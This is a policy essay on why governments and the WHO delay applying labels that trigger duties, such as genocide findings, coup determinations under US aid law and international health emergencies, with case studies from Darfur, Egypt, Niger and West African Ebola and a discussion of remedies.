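The UN investigators Powell had asked for contradicted him in January 2005, reporting that Sudan's government had not pursued a policy of genocide, although they described terrible crimes. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2005) pointed out that many editors and readers took from this only that there had been no genocide, and it called genocide "an unreliable trigger" for action. Powell's case also suffered because US claims about weapons in Iraq had just proved false, and because he had said very little in public about how he inferred intent.

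The same investigators recommended sending the case to the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals. The Bush administration was hostile to the ICC and did not want to give it legitimacy. On 7 January 2005 the US ambassador to the UN, John Danforth, warned Washington in a cable that opposing a referral would put the United States in an "ultimately politically untenable position", because it had used the term "genocide". The cable is published in the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposition to International Criminal Court in 2004-2005 Held Up Peacekeeping* (2011). The administration spent February lobbying African presidents for a different court. On 31 March the United States abstained when the Security Council voted to refer Darfur to the ICC.

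Danforth's cable is the most direct evidence from any of these cases that the word changed a government's conduct. He wrote it before the referral, in confidence, to colleagues who did not want to hear it. He explained that the United States, having accused Sudan of the worst of crimes, could not be seen protecting the accused. European governments were also pressing for the referral, so Washington might have allowed it without Powell's statement. Buchwald and Keith, who reviewed the episode, still single out the referral as the most concrete result.

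Justice over Darfur came slowly. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009 and added genocide to the charges in 2010, but he stayed in power until the army removed him in 2019. The Court's first conviction over Darfur came in October 2025, when it found a janjaweed leader, Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, guilty of war crimes and crimes against humanity; he was not charged with genocide.

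Powell's statement also helped to build public support for action in Darfur. One scholar whom Buchwald and Keith cite calls it the catalyst for the Save Darfur movement, which mobilised very large numbers of Americans. News coverage grew, and Congress became more willing to pay for an expensive peacekeeping force. Even so, the United States was still trying in April 2006 to get the UN to take over from the African Union mission, and a joint force did not replace that mission until the end of 2007. Some officials came to think the movement was making their work harder. Andrew Natsios, Bush's envoy to Sudan, complained in 2007 that campaigners and Congress expected immediate results in a place where everything happened slowly.

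People kept dying in Darfur after Powell spoke. GAO's *Darfur Crisis*, a review by Congress's auditors, examined estimates of up to about 400,000 deaths between February 2003 and August 2005. Those estimates cover periods before and after his statement and are too rough to show whether it affected the toll. In 2006 Ron Capps, a retired officer working for the State Department in Sudan, wrote to Washington that this was genocide and that stopping it would take US or NATO troops, but none went. China and Russia protected Sudan in the Security Council, and the war in Iraq was taking up American troops and attention.

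### Xinjiang, Burma and the Rapid Support Forces

Three later US determinations came long after the main atrocities that they described.

| Subject | Main atrocities | Statement | Delay | Action announced with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, China | Mass detention from spring 2017, then forced birth prevention | Mike Pompeo, 19 January 2021 | Nearly 4 years | No new sanctions |
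| Rohingya in Burma (Myanmar) | August and September 2017 | Antony Blinken, 21 March 2022 | About 4½ years | Nearly $1 million for the UN body collecting evidence |
| Non-Arab groups in Darfur, attacked by the Rapid Support Forces | April to June and November 2023 | Antony Blinken, 7 January 2025 | About 14 to 20 months | Sanctions on the group's leader and seven companies |

Pompeo spoke on his last full day as Secretary of State. The US government had banned imports of cotton and tomatoes from Xinjiang the week before, so his statement did not cause the ban. Blinken, who succeeded him, endorsed the finding, and the White House referred to genocide in December 2021 when it announced that no US officials would attend the Beijing Winter Olympics. That month Congress also passed a law under which customs officers treat all goods from Xinjiang as products of forced labour unless the importer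 proves otherwise. Two administrations' use of the word probably helped the bill, but the House had already passed a version by a huge majority in September 2020. Other governments did not follow. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against even holding a debate on Xinjiang.

The delay over Burma had little to do with a lack of facts. The State Department called the attacks on the Rohingya "ethnic cleansing" in November 2017, and the next year it commissioned a large survey of refugees in Bangladesh, much like the one in Chad. It published the results in September 2018 without saying what crime the attacks amounted to. By the time Blinken called them genocide in 2022, Burma's army had overthrown the civilian government, and Washington no longer had a partnership there to protect. The Gambia had already filed its case against Myanmar in 2019, but Blinken also announced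 money for investigators who collect the evidence such cases need.

The third determination came closest to a warning. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that grew out of the janjaweed, went to war with Sudan's army in April 2023. That year they and allied militias massacred members of the Massalit people in and around El Geneina, in West Darfur. Blinken found in December 2023 that they had committed crimes against humanity and ethnic cleansing. When he added a finding of genocide thirteen months later, with less than two weeks left in office, the RSF had been besieging El Fasher, the army's last major city in Darfur, for more than eight months. The companies he sanctioned were in the United Arab Emirates, a US partner that many governments and investigators accuse of arming the RSF. The sanctions did not cover the Emirati government, which denies the accusation.

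The RSF took El Fasher on 26 and 27 October 2025. AP's *UN experts say destruction by Sudan's rebels in el-Fasher in October* (2026) reported that UN officials put the civilian death toll at several thousand. The following February, the UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) described the killings as indicators of "a genocidal path". The fighters had attacked people because of their ethnicity, raped on a wide scale and made people disappear. Mishra's *Sudan* (2026) names the Zaghawa and the Fur as the communities they singled out. US investigators had interviewed refugees from both peoples in Chad in 2004. Human Rights Watch's *UN Body Finds Hallmarks of Genocide in Darfur* (2026) quotes the mission's warning that the risk of more such violence "remains acute".

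By the summer of 2026 the mission had dropped the qualification. ICTJ's *UN Probe Finds Mass Killings, Gang Rapes by Sudan's RSF* (2026) reports the mission's conclusion that the RSF had committed genocide in El Fasher as deliberate policy. The mission's chairman drew attention to El Obeid, another large city, which RSF fighters had surrounded by then.

### Little effect, or a slow one

El Fasher is the strongest case against the belief that the word protects people. A US Secretary of State had publicly accused the RSF of genocide, and the United States had imposed sanctions, nine months before the RSF took the city. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *What's in a Word?* (2020) had already described Powell's "misplaced hope" in what the word would do for Darfur. Some observers suspect that his statement was an easy substitute for harder measures. Arguing about the word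 also takes time. A Hoover Institution article on Darfur quotes a description of the argument as "a warped diplomatic game" over who will say it first. Governments can also act without the word. NATO bombed Serbia for eleven weeks in 1999 over Kosovo, where the United States never concluded that genocide had occurred.

Those who think that naming works slowly can accept nearly all of this. They expect the word to make later choices harder for the government that used it, as Danforth said it would, and to give campaigners something to hold officials to. They do not expect a statement in Washington to stop a militia. They would count the referral in 2005, the votes for peacekeeping money and the conviction in 2025 as results. The effect is real, but it has mostly helped to punish crimes already committed. Bashir's indictment and the long ICC investigation did not deter the successors of the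 janjaweed from attacking the same communities again.

A handful of cases cannot settle how large the effect is, and governments do not choose at random when to use the word. Sometimes they use it after they have already decided to act. US aircraft, for example, had been bombing Islamic State for a year and a half before the determination. The same seems to have happened with Burundi in 1996, when Washington sent cabinet-level visitors and a special envoy for fear of another Rwanda, and its officials began using the word more readily around the same time. Such cases make the word look more powerful than it is. At other times a minister uses it when little can follow, on the way out of office or years after the massacres, and then it looks weaker than it might have been from a government that intended to act on it. Nobody knows which of these opposing biases is larger.

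A fair comparison would need a government that was undecided about intervening and named the crime early, and none of these cases offers one. In Rwanda, Washington had decided to do very little before the argument over the word had properly begun. Darfur gives some idea of the time involved. The referral to the ICC, the clearest result of Powell's statement, took more than six months, whereas Kuperman estimates that about two thirds of the Tutsi who died in Rwanda were dead in less than a month.

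## Why labels that trigger duties are delayed

Christopher resisted the word "genocide" partly because he feared the demands it would bring, while Powell used it to get other governments to act. The word is a trigger category, an official label whose use brings legal duties or strong expectations of action. Officials have also put off using other trigger categories, such as "military coup" and "international health emergency", when doing so would have had consequences they wanted to avoid.

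### What an official weighs

An official who applies a label that triggers a duty must then either fulfill the duty or let people see the government doing nothing. Both options have drawbacks, but so does silence, and its drawbacks usually grow as deaths mount, reporters keep asking and other governments start using the word. An official will tend to apply the label once silence is worse than the better of the two options.

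Let S(t) be the cost of silence at time t, A the cost of acting, and B the cost of using the label and then being seen not to act. The official uses the label when

S(t) > min(A, B).

In 1994, U.S. officials raised concerns about both the obligations and the political consequences of calling the killings in Rwanda genocide. A Pentagon paper warned that a genocide finding could commit the government to "do something." Susan Rice reportedly asked how using the word would affect the November elections.

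If the duty is weak, officials can use the label early and do little afterwards, because nobody can accuse them of breaking a promise. A stricter duty makes it worse for them to use the label and then do nothing. Once that is worse for them than acting, officials who use the label will also act, but they will wait to use it until staying silent is worse for them than acting. An automatic consequence, an action that must follow the label with no further decision, removes the option of doing nothing. A stricter duty therefore makes officials more likely to act once they have used the label, but less likely to use it.

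The numbers below are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates.

| Duty | Officials use the label | They act after using it | Cases that end in action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Firm | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| Absolute | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |

The absolute duty produces the least action, even though officials almost always honour it. For it to produce as much action as the firm duty, officials would have to use the label in about a quarter of cases instead of a tenth. Different numbers could change the ranking, so the table shows only that the strictest duty need not be the most effective.

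It also assumes that governments never act without the label, but NATO's bombing over Kosovo showed that they sometimes do. If they acted in 10 per cent of the cases they didn't label, the totals would be 19, 30 and 18.5 per cent, and the absolute duty would do almost as well as the weak one.

The main rival explanation is that officials wait because they are unsure of the facts. Applying a serious label wrongly also does harm, and it makes sense to want better evidence when more depends on the answer. If doubt causes the delay, officials should be as uncertain in private as they are in public, and the delay should end when better evidence arrives. If officials are instead avoiding the burdens of acting, they should take longer when more is at stake, even where the facts are equally clear. They should also change their minds when acting becomes less burdensome or silence more damaging, with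 or without new evidence.

### English juries and the death penalty

Governments rarely judge the same facts twice with different consequences at stake. Criminal courts come closer to doing this, because a legislature can change the punishment for a crime without changing what counts as proof of it.

*How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts* (Bindler and Hjalmarsson, 2018) uses the records of London's Old Bailey criminal court from 1772 to 1871, a period when Parliament abolished the death penalty for one offence after another. It compares the change in conviction rates for offences that had lost the death penalty with the change for other offences over the same period. This comparison should largely remove the effect of anything that influenced every trial, such as better policing. The American Revolution also temporarily stopped Britain from shipping convicts overseas, and the paper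 compares verdicts before and after the stoppage.

Bindler and Hjalmarsson found that juries convicted more often when punishments became milder. They describe the effect as large and permanent and found it across categories of crime, though its size differed between male and female defendants. "The punishment at stake is not part of these facts," Bindler told the American Economic Association, "yet we find that it impacts juries' decisions."

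Some jurors may have wanted more proof before sending a person to the gallows, and others may have been sure of guilt but unwilling to see the defendant hang. We can't tell these motives apart from conviction rates. The mix of cases may also have changed. Victims brought most prosecutions themselves, and they may have been more willing to prosecute once the accused no longer faced death. If that brought weaker cases to court, it would have lowered the conviction rate, so the true effect could be larger than the measured one.

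For much of this period, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house was a capital crime, so juries often convicted thieves but valued the goods at 39 shillings to spare them the death penalty. The jurist William Blackstone called this "pious perjury". The State Department's choice of "acts of genocide" was similar, since in both cases people who could see what had happened chose a description they expected to have lighter consequences.

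Officials who name a genocide may have to find troops and money, or answer for not finding them, so they have a stronger motive to avoid the word than jurors had to avoid a conviction. Jurors lost nothing when a defendant was hanged, and their reluctance was probably mercy or conscience. Hjalmarsson thinks the problem extends to police, prosecutors and judges, who may be less willing to enforce a law if they consider its punishment too harsh. Her example is a death penalty for drug trafficking, which might deter nobody if the people enforcing it thought it disproportionate.

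### Iraq and Burundi in 1995

A year after Rwanda, Christopher's State Department faced the question of genocide in two more countries within a few months. Buchwald and Keith have reconstructed both cases.

In 1988 Iraq's government killed Kurds on a huge scale in what it called the Anfal campaign. The State Department rejected the word "genocide". Senator Claiborne Pell introduced a bill that would have imposed sanctions on Iraq and let the president lift them only after certifying that Iraq was not committing genocide against the Kurds. Two years later Iraq invaded Kuwait and became an enemy of the United States.

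The evidence also improved after the Kurds seized large numbers of documents from Iraqi security offices during their 1991 uprising. Human Rights Watch used these to conclude that the campaign had been genocide, and tried to persuade a group of countries to sue Iraq at the International Court of Justice. The Dutch government was interested but did not want to bear the cost and risk alone. In 1994 Human Rights Watch asked Washington to encourage other governments privately.

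Christopher approved a finding in the summer of 1995 that Iraq had committed genocide, but he did not announce it. US embassies in a few countries raised the proposed lawsuit with their host governments, but no more governments joined, and the effort faded the following year. The finding was so little known that State Department officials omitted Iraq from their 2004 list of earlier genocide determinations.

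The finding on Iraq required the United States to do very little, because the killing had ended seven years earlier, sanctions and no-fly zones were already in place, and hardly anyone outside the government knew about the finding. Two participants also recalled colleagues arguing that it would support existing policy by helping to keep up international pressure on Iraq.

Doubt may explain part of the change since 1988, because officials then had much weaker evidence than the captured documents. But it does not explain why Christopher found it easier to use the word "genocide" for Iraq than for Rwanda. Human Rights Watch had to work hard to convince the State Department's lawyers that Iraq had meant to destroy a substantial enough part of its Kurdish population, a requirement the department's lawyers had thought easy to meet in Rwanda.

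In October 1993 officers from Burundi's Tutsi-led army murdered the country's first Hutu president, and both Hutu and Tutsi civilians died in the violence that followed. By 1995 Tutsi militias with suspected links to the security forces were killing Hutu. The US ambassador, Robert Krueger, travelled widely to document the killings, and that spring he began to call them genocide in his cables and in public.

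The State Department assigned its policy coordinator for the region to ask Krueger to reconsider. According to Krueger's memoir, a friend in the department told him he could fill his cables with "the F-word" and cause less consternation. A department lawyer conceded that "acts of genocide" would fit what Krueger had reported. Officials had stopped using that phrase for Rwanda the previous summer, and they do not seem to have used it publicly for Burundi at that point. A former official in the Africa bureau recalled that the internal debate depended partly on the belief that the word "genocide" would increase pressure for US action.

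The United States had good reasons to be careful about using the word "genocide" for Burundi, where both sides had killed civilians. In August 1996 a UN commission found that "acts of genocide" against Tutsi had taken place in October 1993, but it did not examine the later violence, much of which targeted Hutu. A former Tutsi president had just taken power in a coup, and a State Department analyst feared that the one-sided finding would strengthen the Tutsi hardliners around him.

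Still, the department had become less reluctant to use the word before the commission reported. In the spring of 1996, as Washington stepped up its efforts to prevent another Rwanda, Shattuck wrote publicly of "mutual acts of genocide". The State Department's human rights report of January 1997 went further and described much of the violence since 1993 as genocide. Reporters at the press conference did not ask about it. By then a wider war in neighbouring Zaire had drawn their attention away, and the word brought no pressure.

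Officials were also quick to use strong language over Kosovo in 1999. The State Department settled on "ethnic cleansing" within days, and about two weeks after the first NATO air strikes Scheffer spoke publicly of "indicators of genocide". The United States was already at war with Serbia, so using these terms could hardly commit it to much more. Both terms were also easier to justify than a finding of genocide because neither required proof of genocidal intent.

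Governments may avoid a label even when it brings no duty to act. For decades US administrations avoided the word "genocide" for the Ottoman Empire's destruction of its Armenians during the First World War, because they did not want to offend Turkey. The killings were long over, so nobody expected the United States to intervene. Buchwald and Keith point out that some officials had used the word freely before the subject became politically sensitive. Joe Biden finally used it as president in April 2021. A delay that looks like fear of a duty may therefore come from a wish not to offend an accused government that Washington needs.

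### The law on aid after a military coup

In the 1980s, Congress made "coup" a label with legal consequences. The rule, now Section 7008 of the annual act that funds foreign aid, bars many kinds of aid to any government whose "duly elected head of government" has been deposed by a military coup, or by a coup in which the military "plays a decisive role". The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) explains that the main practical effect is to stop military assistance. Humanitarian aid and support for a return to democracy can continue.

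Officials are reluctant to invoke Section 7008, which restricts aid after a coup, for two reasons. Once invoked, the restriction ends only when the Secretary of State certifies that an elected government has taken office, which can take years. The section also had no waiver until Congress added one for the 2023 fiscal year, and officials first used it in 2024, to help Gabon with maritime security. The law is easy to avoid because it sets no deadline for deciding whether a coup has occurred. Lawfare points out that the law's trigger does not depend on officials using the word "coup". The duty to prevent genocide is similar in that respect. In practice, though, aid can continue after a coup while officials say nothing.

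| Case | Takeover | Outcome | Days | Aid at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2013 | 3 July | On 25 July, officials told Congress they would not decide | 22, with no label | About $1.55 billion a year |
| Burma, 2021 | 1 February | Called a coup on 2 February | 1 | A small part of nearly $135 million |
| Niger, 2023 | 26 July | Called a coup on 10 October | 76 | More than $500 million |
| Gabon, 2023 | 30 August | Called a coup on 23 October | 54 | Not stated; $641,000 in the 2017 fiscal year |

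#### Egypt

The Egyptian army removed Mohamed Morsi, the country's first democratically elected president, after large protests against him, and suspended the constitution. ABC News' *Obama Admin* (2013) reported that $1.3 billion a year of the aid at risk went to the Egyptian military. Senators from both parties called Morsi's removal a coup and urged the White House to stop the aid. According to CBS News' *Egypt*, the administration repeatedly said it would study the "complex" facts and reach a verdict.

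The U.S. administration then avoided deciding whether a coup had occurred in Egypt. Al-Masry Al-Youm's *U.S. Does Not Plan Decision on Egypt Coup* (2013) reports that William Burns, the Deputy Secretary of State, told members of Congress in separate briefings that the administration did not plan to make that decision. The law forbade aid after a coup but did not require anyone to determine whether one had occurred, so officials did not have to apply the ban as long as nobody made that finding. In a news report that Coptic Solidarity reposted, a senior official said that the administration would not call it a coup or deny that it was one: "we will just not say."

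Jahangiri and Aziz (2013) of the Middle East Institute called the refusal to take any position unprecedented. At a State Department briefing, in a transcript published by Lawfare, a reporter told the spokeswoman, Jen Psaki, that he could see how this obeyed the letter of the law, but that the law's spirit implied an administration should decide and then cut off the aid. A commentator for the Council on Foreign Relations argued that Morsi's removal plainly met the legal test and that the law made no exception for unpopular leaders. He thought the law was too inflexible, but wanted President Barack Obama to ask Congress for a waiver instead of ignoring it.

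Officials here said that a determination was "not in our national interest". They did not rely on uncertainty about the facts, so it is a poor explanation here. The officials who avoided the word "genocide" in 1994 never gave their political reasons so openly.

Later in 2013 the administration withheld most of the military aid to Egypt, and officials told congressional aides that they had quietly decided to respect the ban. Arab News reported that they still refused to use what the aides called "the C word". Avoiding the label let them control when the aid would resume. From the 2014 fiscal year onwards, Congress made the label less important by passing special language that allowed aid to Egypt despite other laws.

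#### Burma, Niger and Gabon

The State Department's *Department Press Briefing* (2021) records a reporter asking why officials had decided in less than a day whether events in Burma were a coup, after taking three weeks over Egypt. The spokesman, Ned Price, replied that "the facts in this case were stark". The Burmese army had detained the country's elected leaders and taken power. But Egypt's army had also openly removed an elected president. Price also said that most US aid to Burma went to the Rohingya and civil society groups, so the label would affect only a "small sliver" of it. The clear facts and the small effect on aid both favoured a quick decision, and the Burma case alone does not show which mattered more.

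Niger is a better test because its facts were equally clear. Soldiers confined President Mohamed Bazoum to his palace and announced that they had removed him. But the United States had more than a thousand soldiers in the country and used its drone bases there to watch Islamist armed groups across the region. *The United States Designates the Overthrow of Niger's Government a "Coup d'Etat"* (2024), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, explains that Washington held back the coup label to entice the army to reverse course. Besides avoiding the label, officials were using the threat of it as leverage, and they would have lost some of that leverage by applying it on the first day.

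On 5 August 2023, before officials had called the takeover in Niger a coup, they paused nearly $200 million in aid, according to the State Department statement carried by allAfrica. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Risch Statement on Recent Coup in Gabon* (2023), two senior Republicans complained that the failure to use the word left African partners unsure what the administration would do. When officials finally used it in October, one told reporters that they had "exhausted all available avenues" for saving constitutional order, as The Hindu reported. No new evidence about the takeover had prompted the change. Stars and Stripes (2023) put the total aid on hold at more than $500 million.

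In March 2024 Niger's military government ended its military cooperation with the United States, and two months later the two countries agreed that US troops would leave. The fear of losing the bases was therefore reasonable. But Niger ended the cooperation five months after the coup label and after an unsuccessful visit by senior US officials, so the label may have had little effect on the decision.

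Delay does not simply increase with the amount of aid at stake. The Congressional Research Service's *Failed Coup Attempt in Gabon* had described the country as a minor recipient of US aid, yet US officials took 54 days to label the army's takeover there a coup. Some of the delay may reflect doubt about whether the law applied, because it protects only "duly elected" leaders and the army overthrew President Ali Bongo just after a disputed election. Officials may also have found it awkward to name a coup in Gabon before naming the earlier one in Niger. They labeled Gabon's thirteen days after deciding on Niger's. Africanews (2023) noted that when officials paused some aid to Gabon in September, they gave no figure for the money affected.

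The Congressional Research Service lists other coups that officials described in ways that kept the law from applying. In 2009, after soldiers in Honduras arrested the president and forced him into exile, the State Department called it a "coup d'état" but not a "military coup", noting that the legislature and courts had endorsed the army's actions. After the 2010 coup in Niger, the department noted that the ousted president had extended his own rule, which suggested that he was no longer duly elected. US officials described the events in Burkina Faso in 2014 as a "popular uprising".

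These descriptions had some basis, and in Honduras and Niger officials suspended aid anyway. They could then restart some programmes when they chose, instead of waiting for a new elected government. The risk of losing aid does less to explain why US officials did not call the Zimbabwean army's removal of Robert Mugabe in 2017 a coup, because other laws already prohibited the aid that the label would have cut. They had earlier said that his 2013 re-election did not represent the people's will, so they had a legal reason to think the clause did not apply.

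### Health emergencies

The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing from a committee of outside experts. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated response. A declaration allows the director-general to issue temporary recommendations. Governments do not have to follow them, but a declaration can still create considerable expectations and economic damage.

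#### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

When WHO announced on 23 March 2014 that Ebola had appeared in Guinea, there were already reports of infections in neighbouring Liberia and Sierra Leone. CBS News' *Political considerations delayed WHO Ebola response, emails show* describes internal emails and memoranda that the Associated Press later obtained. In mid-April an Ebola specialist in WHO's Africa office warned colleagues in Geneva that they were seeing "the tip of an iceberg".

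On 4 June another scientist, Lucien Manga, emailed Sylvie Briand, the head of the epidemic diseases department, to say that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an emergency. She replied the next day that she saw this as a "last resort" and that diplomacy might work better. On 10 June Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others wrote to the director-general, Margaret Chan. They warned that the disease might soon reach three more countries, but also that a declaration, or even a meeting of the expert committee, "could be seen as a hostile act". Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, 65 days after Manga's email, by which time nearly 1,000 people had died.

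The reasons for delay in these documents included concerns that a declaration could anger the affected governments, harm their economies and affect the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Briand told the Associated Press that for developing countries a declaration was "sort of a death warrant". She was describing harm to Guinea and its neighbours more than to WHO, although WHO needed those governments to cooperate.

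The same consequences gave Guinea a reason to obscure the facts. Its health ministry reported confirmed cases and deaths but not suspected ones. WHO's Ebola specialist Pierre Formenty wrote that the ministry did this to make the outbreak look smaller and reassure foreigners working in the mines. A government spokesman denied that Guinea had hidden anything. If Formenty was right, governments that fear a label's consequences can also delay the evidence for it, which makes it harder to tell real doubt from avoidance.

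WHO gave a technical explanation, and its spokeswoman, Margaret Harris, told reporters that "political considerations did not play a role". According to agency talking points described by CTV News, people crossed West Africa's borders so freely that spread among those three countries did not show a wider danger. WHO was waiting to see whether the disease threatened countries without such constant movement. That happened in late July, when a sick passenger from Liberia reached Nigeria.

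This reading of the rules is coherent, but WHO drafted the talking points after the criticism began, while the memo about a "hostile act" dates from the week of the decision. The United States' disease control agency had activated its own emergency centre on 9 July, before the passenger travelled. The medical charity Doctors Without Borders, which had treated patients from early on, thought it made no sense to deny that an epidemic in three countries was international.

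WHO officials also doubted that a declaration would help. Bruce Aylward, who led the agency's Ebola work, said people had responded by trying to restrict travel when they should have sent staff and money. He told the Associated Press, in Global News' *Emails*, that it was very difficult to say how an earlier declaration would have affected the response. But after the declaration, Obama ordered up to 3,000 troops to the region, and Britain, France, China and Cuba promised clinics or medical workers. Matthieu Kamwa, a former WHO doctor, thought Aylward's reasoning was contradictory because it left no reason to declare any emergency.

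WHO was sometimes quicker to declare emergencies in those years. It declared one over polio in May 2014, under the same director-general and a month before Briand's email. The most affected countries mainly had to make sure that travellers were vaccinated, and there was little risk that other countries would cut them off. In April 2009 WHO had declared an emergency over swine flu within days of learning about the outbreaks in Mexico and the United States. That pandemic proved milder than many had feared, and critics accused WHO of raising a false alarm. The memory of that criticism may have made officials more cautious in 2014, which is a different motive from wanting to avoid the duties a label brings.

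#### Ebola in Congo and COVID-19

Another large Ebola outbreak began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in the summer of 2018. The expert committee advised against declaring an international emergency in October 2018 and again in April and June 2019. By the June meeting, the virus had crossed into Uganda. The committee called the outbreak an emergency for Congo and the region but said it did not meet all the criteria for an international one. Its acting chairman said a declaration offered little benefit and could do harm, because other countries might close their borders or stop flights.

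WHO declared the emergency on 17 July 2019, when more than 1,600 people had died. Days earlier, doctors had found a case in Goma, a city of more than a million people on the Rwandan border. That case was new evidence of danger, so doubt explains the timing better here than in 2014. But the committee was also openly weighing the consequences of the label, although only the facts count under the definition. The label mattered less than in West Africa because WHO and its partners had already been fighting the outbreak for almost a year without a declaration.

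The delay over COVID-19 lasted a week. When the committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, its members were split. China had reported several hundred cases, and nobody had yet found the virus spreading between people elsewhere. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, Chan's successor, did not declare an emergency. He declared one on 30 January, when there were nearly 8,000 cases and evidence of spread between people in several other countries. Critics suspected him of deferring to the Chinese government, whose leaders he visited that week. Deference may have influenced the first decision, but he declared the emergency as soon as clear new evidence arrived, so doubt looks like a much more likely explanation for this delay than for the two-month delay in 2014.

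The label came within a week of the first meeting and obliged governments to do almost nothing, and most did little in response. Many took drastic measures only in March, when hospitals in northern Italy were overflowing and Tedros had begun to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word with no legal force under the health rules at the time.

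## Ways to tie a label to action without rewarding delay

Buchwald and Keith advise against fixing in advance what a government must do once it uses the word "genocide". If a finding of genocide automatically brought sanctions, officials who disliked the sanctions would resist the finding and campaigners who wanted them would lobby for it, whatever the evidence. They suggest a "playbook" of steps that officials should at least consider, such as reinforcing peacekeepers, reviewing aid that benefits the killers and supporting investigators. Officials would go through the list when they first saw a serious risk of mass atrocities, and again when they were seriously considering a finding.

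The opposing argument is that a label with no consequences is too easy to use. In 2004 Powell told senators that a genocide had occurred and that the finding required no new action. Some activists and policymakers told Buchwald and Keith they feared that declaring a genocide could become a substitute for acting on it. A playbook does not remove that danger, because officials can consider every step in it and take none. Buchwald and Keith also want governments that decide against stronger measures to explain their reasons openly instead of avoiding the word. US officials could have given such an explanation in 1994.

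Governments and international bodies have tried several arrangements between a fixed consequence and none at all.

### Acting on risk before anyone has proved the crime

NATO began bombing Serbia over Kosovo on 24 March 1999. Four days later the German defence minister said that genocide had begun in Kosovo, and reporters in Washington asked whether the United States agreed. State Department officials had planned to speak confidently about the crimes they could already establish, such as crimes against humanity, and to say only that there were signs of genocide.

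In *On-the Record Briefing on Atrocities in Kosovo*, Scheffer (1999), the US ambassador for war crimes issues, laid out the evidence on 9 April. He showed reporters a map of burned and shelled towns and villages. Analysts had counted about 250 by then. The parts of Kosovo where few Albanians lived were largely undamaged. Refugees had described summary executions in at least 50 places. He said that this information, taken together, gave a basis for stating that there were "indicators of genocide unfolding in Kosovo". When reporters pressed him to accuse Milosevic of war crimes, he replied that individual guilt was a matter for the tribunal's prosecutor.

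The phrase did not go beyond the evidence. According to Buchwald and Keith, Scheffer wrote in his memoir that it ended journalists' questions about the word "genocide". Officials also said repeatedly that the case for bombing did not depend on a finding of genocide. Buchwald and Keith recommend similar wording for future crises.

But NATO was already at war when the State Department first used the phrase. In August 2014 fighters from Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of northern Iraq that year, trapped about 50,000 Yezidis, members of a religious minority, on Mount Sinjar. President Obama warned of a "potential act of genocide" as he authorised air strikes to prevent it. In both cases a government that had decided to use force described the risk honestly, so neither shows whether such wording would move a government that wanted to stay out. If Christine Shelley had spoken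 of "indicators of genocide" in April 1994, reporters might have found the phrase as evasive as "acts of genocide".

A British dispute over arms exports better illustrates what happens when acting on a risk would have serious drawbacks. Under Britain's export rules, ministers do not license military equipment if there is a clear risk that it might be used in a serious violation of international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war. In August 2024 the Foreign Secretary, David Lammy, concluded that Israel's war in Gaza met that test. The government suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use there, but it exempted parts for the F-35 fighter unless it could identify them as going to Israel. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, asked the High Court to declare the exemption unlawful, partly on the basis of the duty to prevent genocide.

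The government's reasons concerned the whole aircraft programme. Males and Steyn (2025) explain in *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* that British firms are the only source of many parts the aircraft needs, including ejection seats. Spares go into a global pool that Israel can draw on, and officials generally could not tell where a given part would end up. The Defence Secretary advised that stopping supplies to everyone, even briefly, would have a "profound impact on international peace and security" and damage NATO's defences. Ministers considered asking the other countries in the programme to cut Israel off, but decided this had no realistic chance of success.

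Officials accepted that the duty to prevent genocide begins when there is a serious risk of it, the standard that the International Court of Justice set in 2007. But when they assessed that risk in June 2024, they asked whether Israel's conduct approached the "high threshold" for inferring intent, under which genocide must be the only reasonable explanation. They thought there was a plausible alternative, an intense military campaign in a crowded area where Hamas fighters hid among civilians. A government that assesses risk this way will find a serious risk only when it has nearly proved the crime, so a standard based on risk gives very little warning. In July officials decided that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law, but they did not change their view on genocide. They said they had seen no evidence that Israel was deliberately targeting women or children.

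Al-Haq replied that a proper assessment would have found a serious risk, and that the International Court of Justice had already recognised one in its orders in South Africa's case against Israel. Amnesty International UK and Human Rights Watch also made submissions. *UK Arms Exports to Israel*, by their solicitors Deighton Pierce Glynn, summarises the argument that the law permits no exemption once a serious risk exists. That is stricter than the 2007 judgment, which required states to use the means reasonably available to them. Under that judgment, the government could argue that disrupting its allies' air forces was not a reasonable means. The government also argued that nobody could find it in breach unless genocide had taken place. The International Court's ruling on Myanmar in November 2026 has since undermined that defence.

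The High Court refused to let the claim proceed, without deciding whether there was a serious risk. Males and Steyn held that English courts generally cannot apply a treaty that Parliament has not made part of domestic law, and that ministers who answer to Parliament must judge questions of defence and national security. In November 2025, three Court of Appeal judges refused permission to appeal (*The King on the application of Al-Haq*, 2025). They relied partly on the High Court's finding that ministers had not claimed to be applying the licensing rules when they made the exemption. The rules allow the government to announce special measures for particular cases.

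Tying a consequence to risk did make the British government act, since it suspended other licences without waiting for any finding about genocide. But ministers made an exception where they thought following the rule would do the most harm. The argument over genocide then moved to assessments that the public could not read. Amnesty International UK reported that more than sixty parliamentarians had asked the Prime Minister to release them, and that the only one disclosed so far had found "no serious risk of genocide occurring".

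### Letting someone else apply the label

Officials who would have to respond to a serious risk have a reason to judge it small. One remedy is to give the judgement to people who will not have to pay for the response, as aid agencies have done with famine. They use the five-level Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), whose highest level is famine. According to 6abc's *Famine determined in parts of Gaza, 500,000 experiencing 'catastrophic' hunger*, a famine classification requires that 20 per cent of households face an extreme shortage of food and 30 per cent of children be acutely malnourished. The third threshold is a death rate of two adults or four young children in every 10,000 each day. International IDEA's *Global hunger monitor declares state of famine in Gaza Governorate* (2025) adds that clear evidence on two of the three can be enough.

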